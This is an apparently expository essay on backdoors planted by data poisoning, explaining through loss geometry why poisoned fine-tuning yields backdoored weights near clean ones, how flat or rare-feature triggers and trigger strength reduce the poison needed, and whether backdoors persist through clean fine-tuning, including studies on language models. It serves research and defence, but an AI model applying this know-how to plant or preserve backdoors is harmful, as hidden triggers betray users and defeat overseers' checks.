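# Where fine-tuning on poisoned data ends up: backdoored minima near the clean weights, and whether they last

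## Backdoors, fine-tuning and the shape of the loss

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually install one by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want.

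A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned, including any backdoor. An attacker can produce backdoored weights by training a model from scratch on poisoned data, starting from random weights, or by fine-tuning a clean model, which means training it for a while longer on new data, in this case poisoned. Fine-tuning needs far less data, and the backdoored weights it produces usually lie very close to the clean ones, while those trained from scratch lie far away. The shape of the loss, the function that training minimizes, determines why this happens and whether closeness helps a backdoor survive later training.

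### Two examples

The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (2017), the paper that first proposed backdoors for deep networks. It used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits whose bottom right corner is always dark. The attacker copies some training images, brightens one pixel in that corner, and gives the copies a false label, such as 5 for every 1. After training on both the originals and the copies, the network still classifies ordinary digits correctly, but it classifies a 1 with the bright pixel as a 5. The experiment covered all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a baseline network with 99.5% accuracy. On digits with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

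For text, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used rare letter strings such as "cf" as triggers. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative. It gave one scathing review a 0.10% chance of being positive before the attack, and 100% after the attack with "cf" added. The researchers chose rare strings because a common word like "the" would set off the backdoor everywhere, and later training would probably overwrite it. Clean data make almost no use of either the dark corner or the rare word, which matters for where the backdoored weights lie.

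The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For classifiers, researchers count only inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's class. Even a clean model can have an ASR above zero because it misclassifies some inputs. Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2% for a clean review classifier. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and defined ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switch. Since a model that always switched language would also have a high ASR, they checked that the models kept to English without the trigger and with a similar-looking but wrong one.

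### Clean, backdoor and mixed loss

A loss measures how wrong a model is. For a classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label in the data, so a probability of 99% gives a loss of about 0.01 and 1% gives about 4.6. The average loss over a dataset is a function of the model's weights.

Three such averages matter here. The clean loss L_c is the average over clean data. The backdoor loss L_b is the average over triggered data with the attacker's labels, so it is low when the backdoor works. Poisoned training minimizes neither of them alone. It minimizes the mixed loss L_m, the average over both kinds of data together, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, write in this form:

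L_m(θ) = [ L_c(θ) + r · L_b(θ) ] / (1 + r)

Here r is the poisoning ratio, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. At r = 0.5, the clean loss has two thirds of the weight and the backdoor loss has one third. At r = 0, only the clean loss remains.

θ denotes the clean weights, a minimum of the clean loss, and θ* denotes the backdoored weights, a minimum of the mixed loss. The backdoor shifts the weights by δ = θ* − θ. In general, θ is not a minimum of the mixed loss. The clean loss has zero gradient at θ, but the backdoor loss does not, because a clean model gets the triggered examples wrong. Poisoned fine-tuning therefore moves the weights from the first step, and the gradient at that step comes entirely from the poisoned examples.

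### Minima, basins and barriers

If a model has a single weight, its loss can be plotted as a hilly curve, with the weight on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis. The bottom of each valley is a minimum. A marble in thick syrup, released anywhere on the slopes of one valley, slides to the bottom of that valley. The range of weights from which it does so is the minimum's basin. The marble leaves the basin only if something pushes it over one of the hilltops on either side. The barrier height, ΔL, is the rise in loss from the minimum to the lower of those two hilltops.

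Curvature is the second derivative of the loss, the rate at which the slope changes. A small move of size x away from a minimum raises the loss by about half the curvature times x². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but only about 0.005 if it is 1. A minimum with large curvature is called sharp, and one with small curvature is called flat. Both terms are relative to a particular loss, because the same weights can be at a sharp point of the backdoor loss and a flat point of the clean loss.

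Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian H. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the standard approximation around a minimum:

L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + ½ vᵀ H v

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, and at the same minimum some may be very large and others nearly zero. In many dimensions, the hilltop becomes a mountain pass, and the barrier height is the rise from the minimum to the lowest pass out of the basin. The quadratic approximation contains no barrier, because a parabola rises forever. Curvature at the minimum therefore doesn't determine the barrier height, and any theory of escape needs both quantities.

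A one-dimensional slice of the loss can mislead, because its shape depends on the direction of the slice. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several language models in random directions. Benchmark scores stayed the same up to some distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction they could find, the scores collapsed almost immediately. They use "basin" differently from the definition above, to mean a region in which a score does not change. When they measured likelihoods instead of right-or-wrong answers, the surface was smooth, without the flat floor and steep walls. The set of weights at which a backdoor still works is a basin in their sense. It is defined by behaviour, so its edge need not coincide with a pass in any loss.

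### What batch size and learning rate do

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for going downhill in a loss. At each update it draws a small batch of B training examples, computes the average gradient g of their losses, and takes a step against it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

The batch gradient is the true gradient plus a random error, because a batch is only a sample. This error has mean zero and a covariance of roughly Σ/B, where B is the batch size and Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Going from 32 to 128 examples per batch therefore halves the typical error. The learning rate η, by contrast, scales the whole step, including both the true gradient and the error.

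If the learning rates of successive updates add up to T, which roughly determines how far downhill the training goes, there are T/η updates. Each adds noise with covariance η²Σ/B, so the total is TηΣ/B. Batch size and learning rate therefore affect the noise only through the ratio η/B, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) emphasized this for the continuous-time approximation of SGD. Lavie and colleagues describe the ratio as an effective temperature, though the analogy is strict only in special cases, such as when the noise is about equally strong in all directions.

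The rule also needs small steps. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) illustrates the trouble with one weight w and the loss ½kw², where k is the curvature. Under SGD the weight never comes to rest but jitters around the bottom. If single-example gradients have a constant variance σ², the variance of the jitter is

ησ² / [ B k (2 − ηk) ]

For small ηk this is close to ησ²/(2Bk), which depends on η and B only through their ratio. At ηk = 1 this approximation is too low by a factor of two, and as ηk approaches 2 the true jitter grows without bound. According to Lavie and colleagues, modern networks often train with ηk near 2, or briefly above it, when k is their largest curvature.

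### The observation to explain

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* that a very small change to a trained model's weights can be enough to install a backdoor. They named such a change an adversarial weight perturbation. Their main method kept the weights close to the clean model by pulling each one back to within a fixed distance of its clean value after every update. The result therefore established that backdoored weights exist near clean ones, but not that ordinary training would end there.

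Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned clean image and text classifiers on poisoned data, with a five-pixel pattern or the word "cf" as the trigger. They reported that without any constraint, the weights nearly always ended up close to the clean ones. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned weights were a distance of about 2 from the clean ones, compared with 44 for a backdoored model trained from scratch. Both models had an attack success rate above 99% and a clean accuracy close to that of the original.

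The runs from scratch began with a learning rate of 0.1, while the fine-tuning runs used 0.001 with the same batch size of 128, so η/B was a hundred times smaller in fine-tuning than at the start of a run from scratch. Some of the closeness to the clean weights may therefore come from the smaller η/B and not from the loss landscape. A run that starts from random weights also has no particular reason to finish near a given clean model, whether or not its data contain poison. We still need to explain why fine-tuning can install a working backdoor with such a small change in the weights, and why the weights then stay there.

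Zhang and colleagues argue that the mixed loss has a minimum close to the clean weights θ, that SGD finds it early, and that SGD then takes a very long time to leave it. They base the last claim on a formula for the mean escape time, which depends on batch size, learning rate, curvature and barrier height.

### Staying at the minimum and surviving clean training

That escape-time argument applies while poisoned training is still running, when the triggered examples are in the data, the loss is the mixed loss, and θ* is one of its minima. The weights leave θ* when noise carries them over a barrier of the mixed loss into another basin. That basin may also hold a backdoored minimum, so the backdoor may survive the escape.

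Whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data is a separate question. It is the practical one for a defender, since the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists fine-tuning among the ways to clean a model after detecting a backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) call this survival "persistence" in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They point out that when the trigger is absent from the data, the clean objective governs the gradients. In the terms used here, r has dropped to zero, so the mixed loss and its barriers no longer exist.

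To first order, as Kurita and colleagues write it, one step on the clean loss changes the backdoor loss by −η ∇L_b · ∇L_c. Because θ* is a minimum of the mixed loss, the two gradients cancel there, with ∇L_c = −r ∇L_b. A clean step from θ* therefore changes the backdoor loss by +ηr‖∇L_b‖², which is never negative. If the new clean data resemble the old, clean fine-tuning starts by moving the weights in the direction that raises the backdoor loss fastest, however high the barrier around θ* was in the mixed loss. But if the model fits clean and poisoned examples so well that both gradients are almost zero, clean training barely moves the weights at first.

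A backdoor can also survive without a barrier. In another one-weight example, the clean loss is ½hw², with its minimum at w = 0, and the backdoor works as long as w is large enough. Each noiseless clean update multiplies w by (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.005 and a curvature h of 1, w halves in about 140 updates. With h = 0.01, halving takes about 14,000. In the second case the backdoor could easily outlast a short round of fine-tuning, even though the clean loss decreases all the way back to the clean weights, because the loss is nearly flat in that direction.

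This kind of slow decline does occur. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the ASR fell gradually, and at different speeds for models that had all started close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned their image classifiers on clean data, which removed the backdoor completely from the model trained from scratch but only partly from the one close to the clean weights.

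## Why a backdoored minimum exists close to the clean weights

Poisoned fine-tuning adds the backdoor loss, weighted by r, to the clean loss. Zhang and colleagues use this to derive a formula for how far the minimum moves.

### From two minima to a formula for the shift

The derivation starts from the two conditions that make θ and θ* minima of their respective losses:

∇L_c(θ) = 0

∇L_c(θ*) + r ∇L_b(θ*) = 0

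The factor 1/(1 + r) in the mixed loss drops out, because it does not affect where the gradient vanishes.

Now suppose that θ* = θ + δ lies close to θ. The clean gradient starts at zero and changes at a rate given by the second derivatives, so at θ* it is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the clean loss at θ. The backdoor gradient is already large at θ, and as a first approximation it keeps the value it has there, g* = ∇L_b(θ). The second condition becomes Hδ + r g* ≈ 0, which gives

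δ ≈ −r H⁻¹ g*

At the backdoored minimum, two forces balance. The poisoned examples push the weights with a constant force −r g*, and the clean examples pull them back with a force that grows with distance, faster where the curvature is larger. The same push therefore moves the weights a hundred times as far in a direction with curvature 0.04 as in one with curvature 4.

A shift is of use to an attacker only if it installs the backdoor. Say that this happens once the backdoor loss has fallen by an amount D. To first order, a shift δ changes the backdoor loss by g*ᵀδ, which for the shift above is −r g*ᵀH⁻¹g*. The smallest sufficient poisoning ratio is then

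r₀ = D / (g*ᵀ H⁻¹ g*)

The clean loss has zero slope at θ, so a small shift δ raises it only at second order, by ½δᵀHδ. Substituting the shift gives ½r² g*ᵀH⁻¹g*, which equals ½r₀D at the ratio r₀. The clean loss rises in proportion to r², while the backdoor loss falls in proportion to r. If a backdoor needs a ratio of 0.02, the clean loss rises by one hundredth of the amount the backdoor loss falls.

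For the length of the shift at r₀, the same substitution gives

‖δ‖ ≈ D / ( ‖g*‖ cos(g*, H⁻¹g*) )

where the cosine is that of the angle between the vectors g* and H⁻¹g*. Zhang and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the change needed to install the backdoor. To first order, no shift shorter than D/‖g*‖ can lower the backdoor loss by D, and a shift of exactly that length has to go straight against the gradient. The cosine accounts for the extra length when the poisoned minimum lies in some other direction. There is a reason for the detour: of all the shifts that lower the backdoor loss by D, this one raises the clean loss least.

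### An example with two weights

In an example model with two weights, the clean Hessian is H = diag(4, 0.04), the backdoor gradient has length 1, and the required fall is D = 0.5. The clean loss curves steeply along the horizontal axis and is nearly flat along the vertical axis.

If the backdoor gradient lies along the flat axis, g* = (0, −1), then H⁻¹g* = (0, −25) and g*ᵀH⁻¹g* = 25. The smallest sufficient ratio is 0.5/25 = 0.02, or one poisoned example for every fifty clean ones. The shift is (0, 0.5), and the clean loss rises by ½ × 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.005. If the gradient lies along the steep axis instead, the smallest sufficient ratio is 2, the shift is (0.5, 0), and the clean loss rises by 0.5, as much as the backdoor loss falls.

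| Backdoor gradient g* | Smallest r | Length of δ | Rise in clean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, −1), flat axis | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| (−1, 0), steep axis | 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.055 | 0.82 | 0.014 |
| (−0.995, −0.0995) | 1.01 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The distance to the backdoored minimum is the same on both axes. It depends on whether the gradient lies along an eigenvector of H, not on which eigenvector. Flatness determines how much poison the attacker needs and how much the clean loss rises. Zhang and colleagues recommend the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue because, as their appendix explains, it changes the clean loss less.

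With the oblique gradient (−0.8, −0.6), the poisoned minimum is shifted by about (0.01, 0.82), almost entirely along the flat axis, even though the gradient's larger component is along the steep one. A step of (0.4, 0.3), straight against the gradient, would be shorter, with length 0.5, and would lower the backdoor loss by the same amount, but it would raise the clean loss by 0.32 instead of 0.014.

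The last row of the table is the worst case for these two curvatures. The gradient is less than six degrees from the steep axis, yet the shift is five times as long as it would be on the axis. The worst-case factor is roughly half the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. With a ratio of a hundred million, which is not implausible for a large network, the shift could be thousands of times longer than D/‖g*‖. So the formula doesn't guarantee a nearby minimum for every backdoor. The backdoor's gradient has to point in a favourable direction, which depends largely on the choice of trigger.

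### Why a blank corner or a rare word suits a backdoor

Logistic regression gives a simple example of how the trigger relates to the Hessian. The model computes a score θᵀx from the input features x and turns it into a probability p for the positive class. The Hessian of its loss on clean data, H, is the average of p(1 − p) x xᵀ over that data. If a feature is always zero in clean data, such as a corner pixel that is always dark, its row and column in H are zero. An attacker who uses that pixel as the trigger can change its weight without changing any prediction on clean data.

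A rare word comes close to this. Suppose a feature is 1 when a text contains the word and 0 otherwise. Because p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the curvature along that feature's weight is at most a quarter of the word's frequency. This bound is 0.000025 for a word that appears in one text out of 10,000 and 0.225 for a word that appears in nine out of ten.

The trigger's strength matters too. Suppose the attacker adds a pattern Δ to inputs of the negative class and relabels them as positive. A clean model gives these inputs a probability near zero of being positive, so the backdoor gradient is roughly −(x̄ + Δ), where x̄ is the average of the inputs that the attacker altered. The Δ part falls on the blank features, while the x̄ part falls on ordinary features and pushes the model to classify normal negative inputs as positive, which raises the clean loss. A stronger pattern makes the gradient longer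 and turns it towards the blank, flat direction. If a clean image has a score of −5 (a probability of 0.7%), a trigger pixel of brightness 1 needs a weight of 10 to bring the score to +5. At brightness 10, a weight of 1 is enough.

H depends on a feature's mean square, which includes its average as well as its variance, although Zhang and colleagues describe suitable features as having low variance. A pixel that is white in every image has zero variance but a large mean square. It still gives a flat direction if the model has a constant term, because raising the pixel's weight and lowering the constant by the same amount leaves every clean score unchanged. An attacker could then trigger the backdoor by darkening that pixel.

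Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, reached nearly the same advice without looking at weights. They bounded the prediction error of a poisoned model on clean and on triggered inputs, and found that the best trigger of a given size points in the direction in which the density of clean data decays fastest. For Gaussian data, this is the direction of smallest variance. The squared size of a trigger in that direction must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples for the poisoned model to be as accurate on both kinds of input as a clean model is on clean ones. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size along it will work in this sense, because the poisoned examples have no clean neighbours with a contradicting label. In logistic regression, the same lack of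 variation makes the clean loss flat in that direction.

Their experiments support the effect of trigger strength. With a 3×3 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, raising the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30, out of a maximum of 255, increased accuracy on triggered images from 51% to 99%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 82% to 93%, as the two kinds of image became easier to tell apart. But these results are only about error, and a model could have low error on both kinds of input even if its weights were far from the clean ones.

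*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers trained on two Gaussian classes, with a penalty on large weights. It considers a loss such as the logistic one, in the limit of unlimited data, and assumes that the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. Under these conditions, it proves that the backdoored minimum converges to the minimum of the clean part of the loss as the training trigger grows. The proof compares the backdoored minimum with the clean weights plus a component of size 1/√α along the trigger, where α is the trigger's strength. At α = 10,000, the added component is only 0.01, but it raises the score of a triggered input by 100, which is enough to make the loss on the poisoned examples almost vanish.

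This is the clearest proof available that a backdoored minimum can lie arbitrarily close to a clean one. It also shows a drawback for the attacker. Weights with such a small component along the trigger respond to a trigger of strength 10,000 but barely respond to a weak one. Flynn and colleagues fixed the trigger's strength at test time, as it would be for a sticker on a road sign, and varied only its strength in training. As the training strength increased, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then declined. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same pattern on two CIFAR-10 classes. Wang and colleagues found no such decline because in their setting the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues also proved that the trained weights have their largest component along the trigger when the trigger points in the direction of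 smallest variance.

The shift formula also shows how much stronger the trigger must be when there is less poison. In a linear model with a strong trigger, g* grows in proportion to α, so the fall in backdoor loss, r g*ᵀH⁻¹g*, grows as rα². The trigger strength needed to reach a given success rate is therefore proportional to r^(−1/2). *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this law from the exact minimum of a linear classifier and shows how it changes when the model has one nonlinear unit that responds to the square of the trigger. The gradient for that unit's coefficient grows as α², so the effect on triggered inputs grows as rα⁴ and the required strength scales only as r^(−1/4). If the attacker uses 10,000 times less poison, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in the linear model but only 10 times as strong in the nonlinear one.

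In both models, clean accuracy changes only at second order in the fraction of poison, consistent with the r² in the clean loss. On Gaussian data fitted to the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the nonlinear unit and 15% without it. Seddik and Seddik fixed the unit's direction at its best value. When they let gradient descent learn the direction instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum, so fixing it seems a tolerable idealization. According to one passage in the paper, triggers along high-variance directions raise the clean loss less, but the paper's formula gives the opposite, in agreement with the other results.

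### Confining the weights to a box

Garg and colleagues had directly tested whether backdoored weights exist near the clean ones a year before the derivation. They let each weight move by at most ε, which kept the network inside a small box around the clean model. They added one poisoned copy of every clean example (r = 1) and trained the network to reproduce the original model's predictions on the clean examples.

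For images they used CIFAR-10, with a black 5×5 patch in the lower right corner as the trigger and "dog" as the attacker's class. For text they put the word "trigger" at the start of film reviews, with "positive" as the attacker's class. The table gives their results for a 32-layer image network and a small convolutional text network. The original models had clean accuracies of 92.3% and 80.0%. The backdoor accuracy counts all triggered test inputs, including any already in the attacker's class, so chance is about 10% for the images and 50% for the reviews. The last column is the length of δ as a percentage of the length of θ.

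| Network | Box size ε | Backdoor accuracy | Clean accuracy | Weight change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 0.002 | 36.8% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Images | 0.005 | 99.4% | 90.4% | 4.8% |
| Images | 0.01 | 99.96% | 91.5% | 7.6% |
| Images | no limit | 99.99% | 91.8% | 10.3% |
| Text | 0.001 | 52.1% | 79.6% | 0.07% |
| Text | 0.005 | 72.1% | 72.8% | 0.30% |
| Text | 0.01 | 92.5% | 75.8% | 0.54% |
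| Text | 0.1 | 100% | 78.9% | 0.65% |
| Text | no limit | 100% | 79.8% | 0.67% |

Changing the weights by about 5% was enough for a nearly perfect backdoor in the image network, and well under 1% was enough in the text network. Deeper image networks were easier to backdoor in the smallest box (ε = 0.002), where backdoor accuracy rose from 18% with 20 layers to 75% with 56. A likely reason is that a deeper network has more weights, so many tiny changes can add up to a larger effect.

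In the text network, clean accuracy drops from 80% to 73% as the box widens a little, then recovers as it widens further. Garg and colleagues guessed that training in a tight box favours the backdoor at the expense of clean accuracy, and that training in a larger box can achieve both.

The two-weight example suggests why. For g* = (−0.8, −0.6), the poisoned minimum needs a shift of 0.82 along the flat axis. If a box limits each weight to a change of 0.4, moving along the flat axis can lower the backdoor loss by only 0.24. The remaining 0.26 has to come from a move of 0.325 along the steep axis, which raises the clean loss by 0.21 instead of 0.014. With a limit of 0.1, the backdoor can't succeed, but the clean loss rises by no more than 0.02. The clean loss therefore rises most in a box of intermediate size, where the backdoor can succeed only if the weights move along steep directions. The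 pattern in the text network fits this well, though nobody measured the curvature along the paths that these runs took.

Backdoored weights at the wall of the box are also not at a minimum of the loss, because the gradient would still push them outwards if the wall were removed. In the image network, the backdoor already worked at less than half the distance that the unconstrained run reached. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the backdoor works in a region near the clean weights, but weaker evidence that the nearest minimum is equally close.

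### The smallest change that alters an output

How close can backdoored weights be at best? Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, answered this exactly for changes to a single layer. They left the loss aside and asked for the smallest change in one layer's weight matrix that produces a prescribed change in the network's outputs. Let the columns of a matrix A hold the inputs to that layer, one column per example, and let ΔB hold the changes that the layer's outputs must undergo. The smallest change is

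ΔW = ΔB A⁺

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that are not square or not invertible.

For a single example with layer input a, the length of this change is ‖Δb‖/‖a‖. In the last layer, the prediction flips when the second-place class overtakes the first. If the first-place class leads by a score of γ, the smallest weight change that closes the gap lowers its score by γ/2 and raises the other by γ/2. This change has length γ/(√2 ‖a‖), which is about 0.28 for a lead of 4 and an input of length 10.

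A backdoor has to flip the predictions on triggered inputs without changing those on clean ones. The formula covers this case too. Suppose the trigger adds a component v to a hidden layer's input, and v is perpendicular to that layer's inputs on all clean examples. The smallest change to the layer's weights is then Δb vᵀ/‖v‖². It has no effect on clean inputs, since they have no component along v, and it produces the full change Δb on triggered ones. The direction v therefore acts like the blank pixel, and a hidden layer can have such a direction even when the image has no blank corner. The weight change has length ‖Δb‖/‖v‖, so a trigger that the earlier layers represent strongly needs only a small one.

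Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorted points in the plane into four classes. For the input they chose, the formula gave the smallest change that could flip the prediction as 0.42 in the first layer and about 0.10 in the fourth and fifth. They then trained one layer at a time to flip it, with a penalty on the size of the change. The smallest changes that worked were 0.110 in the fourth layer and 0.112 in the fifth, compared with theoretical minima of 0.104 and 0.105, and no successful run went below the minimum.

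The exact formula assumes that the part of the network after the changed layer is locally invertible, so that a desired output determines what the layer must produce. Large networks generally violate this assumption. For the language model Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the later layers with a linear approximation, and they describe the result as a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate. The analysis indicated that later layers need smaller changes than earlier ones.

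They also give a cruder bound that holds for any architecture and for changes in many layers at once. If the outputs change by at most L per unit of weight change, no weight change shorter than γ/(√2 L) can flip a prediction. Like D/‖g*‖ in the derivation above, this is a required change divided by a sensitivity. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, one input had a lead γ of 2.55 and an estimated L of about 564, so the bound is 0.0032. When they pruned the network by setting some of its weights to zero, the prediction stayed the same after a change of length 0.073 and flipped at 0.091. Both lengths are far above the bound, but pruning is not aimed at flipping that prediction, and a targeted change would presumably be shorter. L was also estimated at the original weights and could be larger nearby.

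### Where the approximation fails

The weakest point of the derivation is that it inverts H, the clean Hessian. In a large network, many eigenvalues of H are close to zero. For a feature that is always blank, which is the best case for the attacker, the eigenvalue is exactly zero, so H has no inverse and the formula fails.

The approximation also needs a small r, but Zhang and colleagues poisoned at a ratio of 50%, which is r = 0.5 by their definition, and Garg and colleagues used r = 1. In the flat-axis example, r = 0.5 gives a shift of 12.5 and a fall in backdoor loss of 12.5. The loss can't fall that far, because it starts at 5 and can't go below zero. The bound on the length of δ avoids this problem only because it refers to the minimum at r₀, the smallest ratio that works, rather than the minimum at the ratio the attacker uses.

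Both problems have the same cause. The derivation holds the backdoor gradient constant, but that gradient shrinks as the backdoor takes hold. Including the Hessian of the backdoor loss, H_b, gives a better approximation:

(H + r H_b) δ ≈ −r g*

Suppose the backdoor loss has a curvature of 0.5 along the flat axis. The shift at r = 0.5 is then 1.7 instead of 12.5, and no amount of poison can push it past 2, where the backdoor loss has its own minimum. Even at r = 0.02, the shift is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the smallest sufficient ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.033. The original formula is accurate only if rH_b is small compared with H, and that condition can fail even at modest ratios in the flat directions that a good trigger exploits.

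The correction mostly helps the argument. In a direction where the clean loss is almost flat, the distance to the backdoored minimum depends on how far the weights must move to fit the triggered examples, which isn't far for a strong trigger. But in a deep network H_b can have negative eigenvalues, because the clean weights are not near a minimum of the backdoor loss. If these eigenvalues outweigh the curvature of the clean loss, the approximation has no minimum near θ. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem because its loss never curves downwards.

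If only the poisoned examples contain the trigger pixel, and all of them have the same label, a larger weight on that pixel always lowers the loss a little more. The slope gets gentler as the weight grows, but the loss never reaches a minimum at any finite weight. Weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero, creates a finite minimum by adding a small constant to every curvature. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0005 for their image networks. With that coefficient, r = 0.5 and all other weights held fixed, the earlier image with a score of −5 and a trigger pixel of brightness 1 gives a pixel weight of about 9.3, and the model assigns the attacker's label a probability of nearly 99%. The penalty in the analysis by Flynn and colleagues has the same effect. For real networks, it's probably better to picture the "nearby minimum" as a long, shallow trough than as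 a sharply defined point.

Another simplification is that H is constant between θ and θ*. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) measured sharper minima of the clean loss in backdoored models than in benign ones, so the curvature may well increase from θ to θ*.

I am still fairly confident in the basic claim for typical triggers, because the box experiments support it without relying on any expansion.

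The derivation does not show whether training reaches this minimum, because it compares two end points and does not follow the updates between them. δ is measured from the clean weights, but neither condition requires training to start there. The minimum also exists for a run that starts from random weights, though such a run usually ends far from it.

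## Why training from a clean model reaches the nearby minimum first

The mixed loss of a deep network has many minima, and fine-tuning ends at one close to the clean weights. A simple explanation is that this minimum lies directly downhill from them. Zhang and colleagues used another explanation in 2021, that the time SGD needs to reach a minimum grows exponentially with its distance from the starting weights. The simple explanation is probably enough, and the evidence for the exponential law comes from a different kind of training.

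### Downhill from the clean weights

Fine-tuning starts out straight against the backdoor gradient, and the clean examples then pull back until the two forces balance at θ*. If the steps are small and free of noise, and the quadratic approximation holds all the way to θ*, the weights approach θ* without overshooting. In a direction where the mixed loss has curvature k, they have covered this share of the way once the learning rates add up to T:

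1 − e^(−kT)

The distance from θ therefore never exceeds ‖δ‖, and the weights settle first in the steep directions.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the full dataset, they took 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so T was 20. They also used momentum, which adds 0.9 of the previous update to each new one. This has roughly the same effect as making T ten times larger. With T = 200, the weights move more than 99.9% of the way to the minimum in directions where the curvature is 0.04, but only 18% where it is 0.001. Fine-tuning may therefore stop well short of the minimum in the flattest directions, which would also keep the weights close to the clean ones.

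All this assumes that θ lies in the basin of θ*, which isn't guaranteed in a deep network. Noiseless descent can't cross a pass higher than its starting point, but the mixed loss is high at the clean weights. If the clean loss at θ is near zero, the backdoor loss is 5 and r is 0.5, then the mixed loss is 1.67, and descent could cross any pass lower than that into another minimum. Logistic regression with weight decay avoids this problem because it has only one minimum, but for the same reason a random start would lead to the same weights as a clean one, which doesn't happen in deep networks.

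### A random walk on a rough loss

The exponential law comes from Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*. They trained a 44-layer image network from random weights with several batch sizes, and recorded how far the weights had moved from their starting point during the initial phase, when the learning rate is high. For every batch size, the distance grew like the logarithm of the number of updates t:

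‖wₜ − w₀‖ ~ log t

If the distance doubles between update 100 and update 10,000, it doesn't double again until update 100 million. On a flat loss, pure noise would make the distance grow much faster, in proportion to √t.

To explain the slow growth, they used a model from physics in which a particle moves randomly over a random landscape. The model assumes that the typical difference in loss between two points a distance d apart grows like d^(α/2), for a constant α. To travel a distance d, the particle has to cross barriers of about that height, and the time it takes noise to carry it over a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. So t ~ exp(d^(α/2)), which means d ~ (log t)^(2/α). The observed law, d ~ log t, corresponds to α = 2.

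Hoffer and colleagues checked this value separately. They made 1,000 jumps from random initial weights, in random directions and of lengths up to about 10, and recorded the loss after each. The spread of the losses grew in proportion to the length of the jump, as expected if α = 2. This is weak evidence for barriers because the loss on a smooth slope also changes in proportion to distance. A Gaussian random landscape that obeyed the rule exactly at all distances would be a tilted plane, with no barriers.

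Logarithmic growth doesn't require barriers either. Hoffer and colleagues cite a later proof that it also occurs in logistic regression when a linear boundary can separate the classes. The loss then has no finite minimum, and its slope shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. With a single weight w and the loss e^(−w), small steps from w = 0 give w ≈ log(1 + T). The weight of a trigger pixel that appears only in poisoned examples grows this way if weight decay is negligible.

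### Does the law hold for a clean start?

Zhang and colleagues applied the law to the distance between the clean weights and other backdoored minima. Under this law, if 20,000 steps took the weights a distance of 2.1, reaching a minimum 44 away would take about 10⁹⁰ steps. But the law describes the early phase of training from random weights at a high learning rate, whereas fine-tuning starts from trained weights and uses a low learning rate.

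Measurements on trained networks give a different law. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) resumed training five image networks already trained on ImageNet, for ten more epochs (passes through the data). The networks didn't improve much, but their weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps, tᶜ. At c = 1, the value for an ordinary random walk, going 21 times as far takes 441 times as many steps, which is a lot of training but far less than 10⁹⁰.

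In the same experiments, a formula that treats the loss as a single quadratic bowl correctly predicted the length of each step across a range of learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Kunin and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the networks had stayed in one basin as their weights drifted. However, these networks continued training on data they had already learned, while poisoned fine-tuning begins with a strong push from new examples.

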